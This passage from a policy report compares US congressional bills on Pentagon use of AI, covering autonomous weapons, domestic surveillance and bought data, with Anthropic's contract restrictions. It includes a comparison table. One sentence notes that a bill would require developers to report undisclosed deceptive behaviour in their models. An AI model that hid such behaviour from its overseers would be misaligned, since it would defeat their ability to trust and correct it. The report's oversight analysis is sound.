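The committee did not propose to ban autonomous weapons and even urged the department to "maximize uses" of such technology. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Pentagon's directive uses but does not define. The required features would make the phrase more concrete, but a weapon could still choose its own targets. The weapons provisions would therefore be weaker than Anthropic's ban, but they would apply to every supplier. A developer could ask for a stricter term, though the department could answer that Congress had already considered the matter.

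The surveillance provision might do more. The Senate bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That description omits the word "mass", so the ban could protect even a single person, including a foreigner living in the country. If the final law were that broad, it would largely replace Anthropic's surveillance restriction. But the Arms Control Association found the text less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals, and vague wording could let the department argue that ordinary intelligence work was exempt.

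Slotkin had expected her proposal to be in the committee's starting text, known as the base text. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The committee mostly used a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. Some limits on military AI therefore had support from both parties while a Republican administration was fighting Anthropic in court.

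The House Armed Services Committee's bill would leave more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. This section comes directly after one on deploying AI models rapidly. Under the bill, a developer's contract might remain the only firm limit set from outside the department.

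*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee by mid-October. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, when it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60.

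A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It looks like a compromise between the chambers, since it provides for a joint explanatory statement and includes unrelated laws on water projects and forests. The limits described here come from the June drafts, which the negotiators could rewrite or drop. None of them takes effect unless both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

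### Separate bills on surveillance, weapons and bought data

Senate Democrats began drafting their own limits soon after the Pentagon designated Anthropic. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported on 11 March that Adam Schiff of California was writing a bill on AI in warfare and surveillance. Slotkin introduced her own bill six days later.

Slotkin's bill is weaker than its publicity. In the press release *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin's office promised that the bill would stop autonomous weapons from killing "without human authorization". The bill, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", a standard that a commander could arguably meet without approving each target. The bill also bans spying on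 people in the United States unless there is a legal reason. Slotkin's summary, the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), describes this provision as reinforcing existing protections. Because the ban exempts legal surveillance, it would add little to a contract that allows any lawful use.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the most detailed proposal on 2 June. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would bar the department from using AI to process information about a U.S. person in the United States for certain purposes, including matching the person's identity across datasets, mapping their habits or contacts, giving them a risk score and compiling a dossier. This wording avoids arguments about what counts as "surveillance" or "mass". The ban would apply however the department got the data, including by buying phone records from a broker.

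A separate clause on bought, public and leaked data is much weaker. It applies only when the department's "primary purpose" is to get around other legal protections, and an agency could nearly always name another purpose.

The bill has exceptions for cybersecurity, for people who consent, and for protecting the department from a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". Under the last exception, an analyst who wanted to profile a crowd of protesters would need evidence of a particular threat to the department's people, property or operations, and the presence of a nearby base would not be enough.

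Gillibrand's bill would ban most autonomous weapons but allow several defensive ones. The military could use a supervised autonomous weapon against the first of Emil Michael's hypothetical attacks, a drone swarm approaching a base full of soldiers. His second example is a hypersonic missile. If the missile were aimed at a city, the exception for supervised weapons wouldn't apply, because it covers only crewed bases and vehicles. But if an operator selected the missile and a weapon then intercepted it, the bill would treat the weapon as semi-autonomous and allow it. In every case, the secretary would first have to certify that the weapon had passed legal review and realistic testing.

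The bill also covers software that only recommends targets, which Anthropic's ban does not. A senior official would have to approve such software before the military used it in operations, and the department would normally have to notify Congress 15 days beforehand.

The table compares Anthropic's terms with two of the proposals. The Senate column relies on published summaries of the surveillance provision, so exceptions in the full text could change the first two answers.

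| Pentagon use of AI | Anthropic's terms | Senate committee's defence bill | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling 20,000 protesters in a US city from bought data | Forbidden | Apparently forbidden | Forbidden without a specific threat |
| Profiling one American at home | Probably allowed | Apparently forbidden | Forbidden without a specific threat |
| Profiling thousands of Americans who live abroad | Forbidden | Apparently not covered | Not covered |
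| Shooting down uncrewed drones near a base, with an operator watching | Probably allowed | Allowed after review | Allowed after certification |
| Sending drones to find and kill soldiers, with no person choosing targets | Forbidden | Possibly allowed after review, if an operator can intervene | Forbidden |

For most of these uses, Gillibrand's bill would replace Anthropic's two restrictions with legal ones at least as strict. Anthropic's terms would still matter for Americans abroad. The bill would also require developers to report some problems with their models, including previously undisclosed deceptive behaviour, to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds. These reports might ease the government's worry about hidden changes.

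Some people doubt that such bills would slow the military down. A critic in Responsible Statecraft called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military from using AI. The critic is right about most uses, but Gillibrand's bill would prohibit most fully autonomous weapons.

Her bill had no co-sponsors when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also urged Congress to use the defence bill to set such limits.

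Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills restrict only the Defense Department, including the NSA. They would not stop the FBI or the immigration service from using a model to track people, although some of the first disputes between Anthropic and the administration were over federal law enforcement. MeriTalk describes another June bill whose limits would also apply when the Pentagon gives other agencies logistics, intelligence or operational support. That would prevent a civilian agency from having the military run an analysis that the military could not run for itself, but the agency could still run the analysis with its own model. A developer's usage policy would therefore still add limits on civilian police work that these bills do not.

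Congress could instead restrict surveillance regardless of the technology an agency uses. A bill introduced on 10 June would ban reverse targeting, in which an agency officially targets a foreigner abroad to collect the messages of someone in the United States. BillTrack50's *A bill to implement reforms relating to foreign intelligence surveillance authorities* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. A general ban on buying Americans' data without a court order, which civil liberties groups were still seeking in November, would do more to replace Anthropic's surveillance restriction. Such a ban would cover every agency and every model, and would stop an agency before it had any data to analyse.
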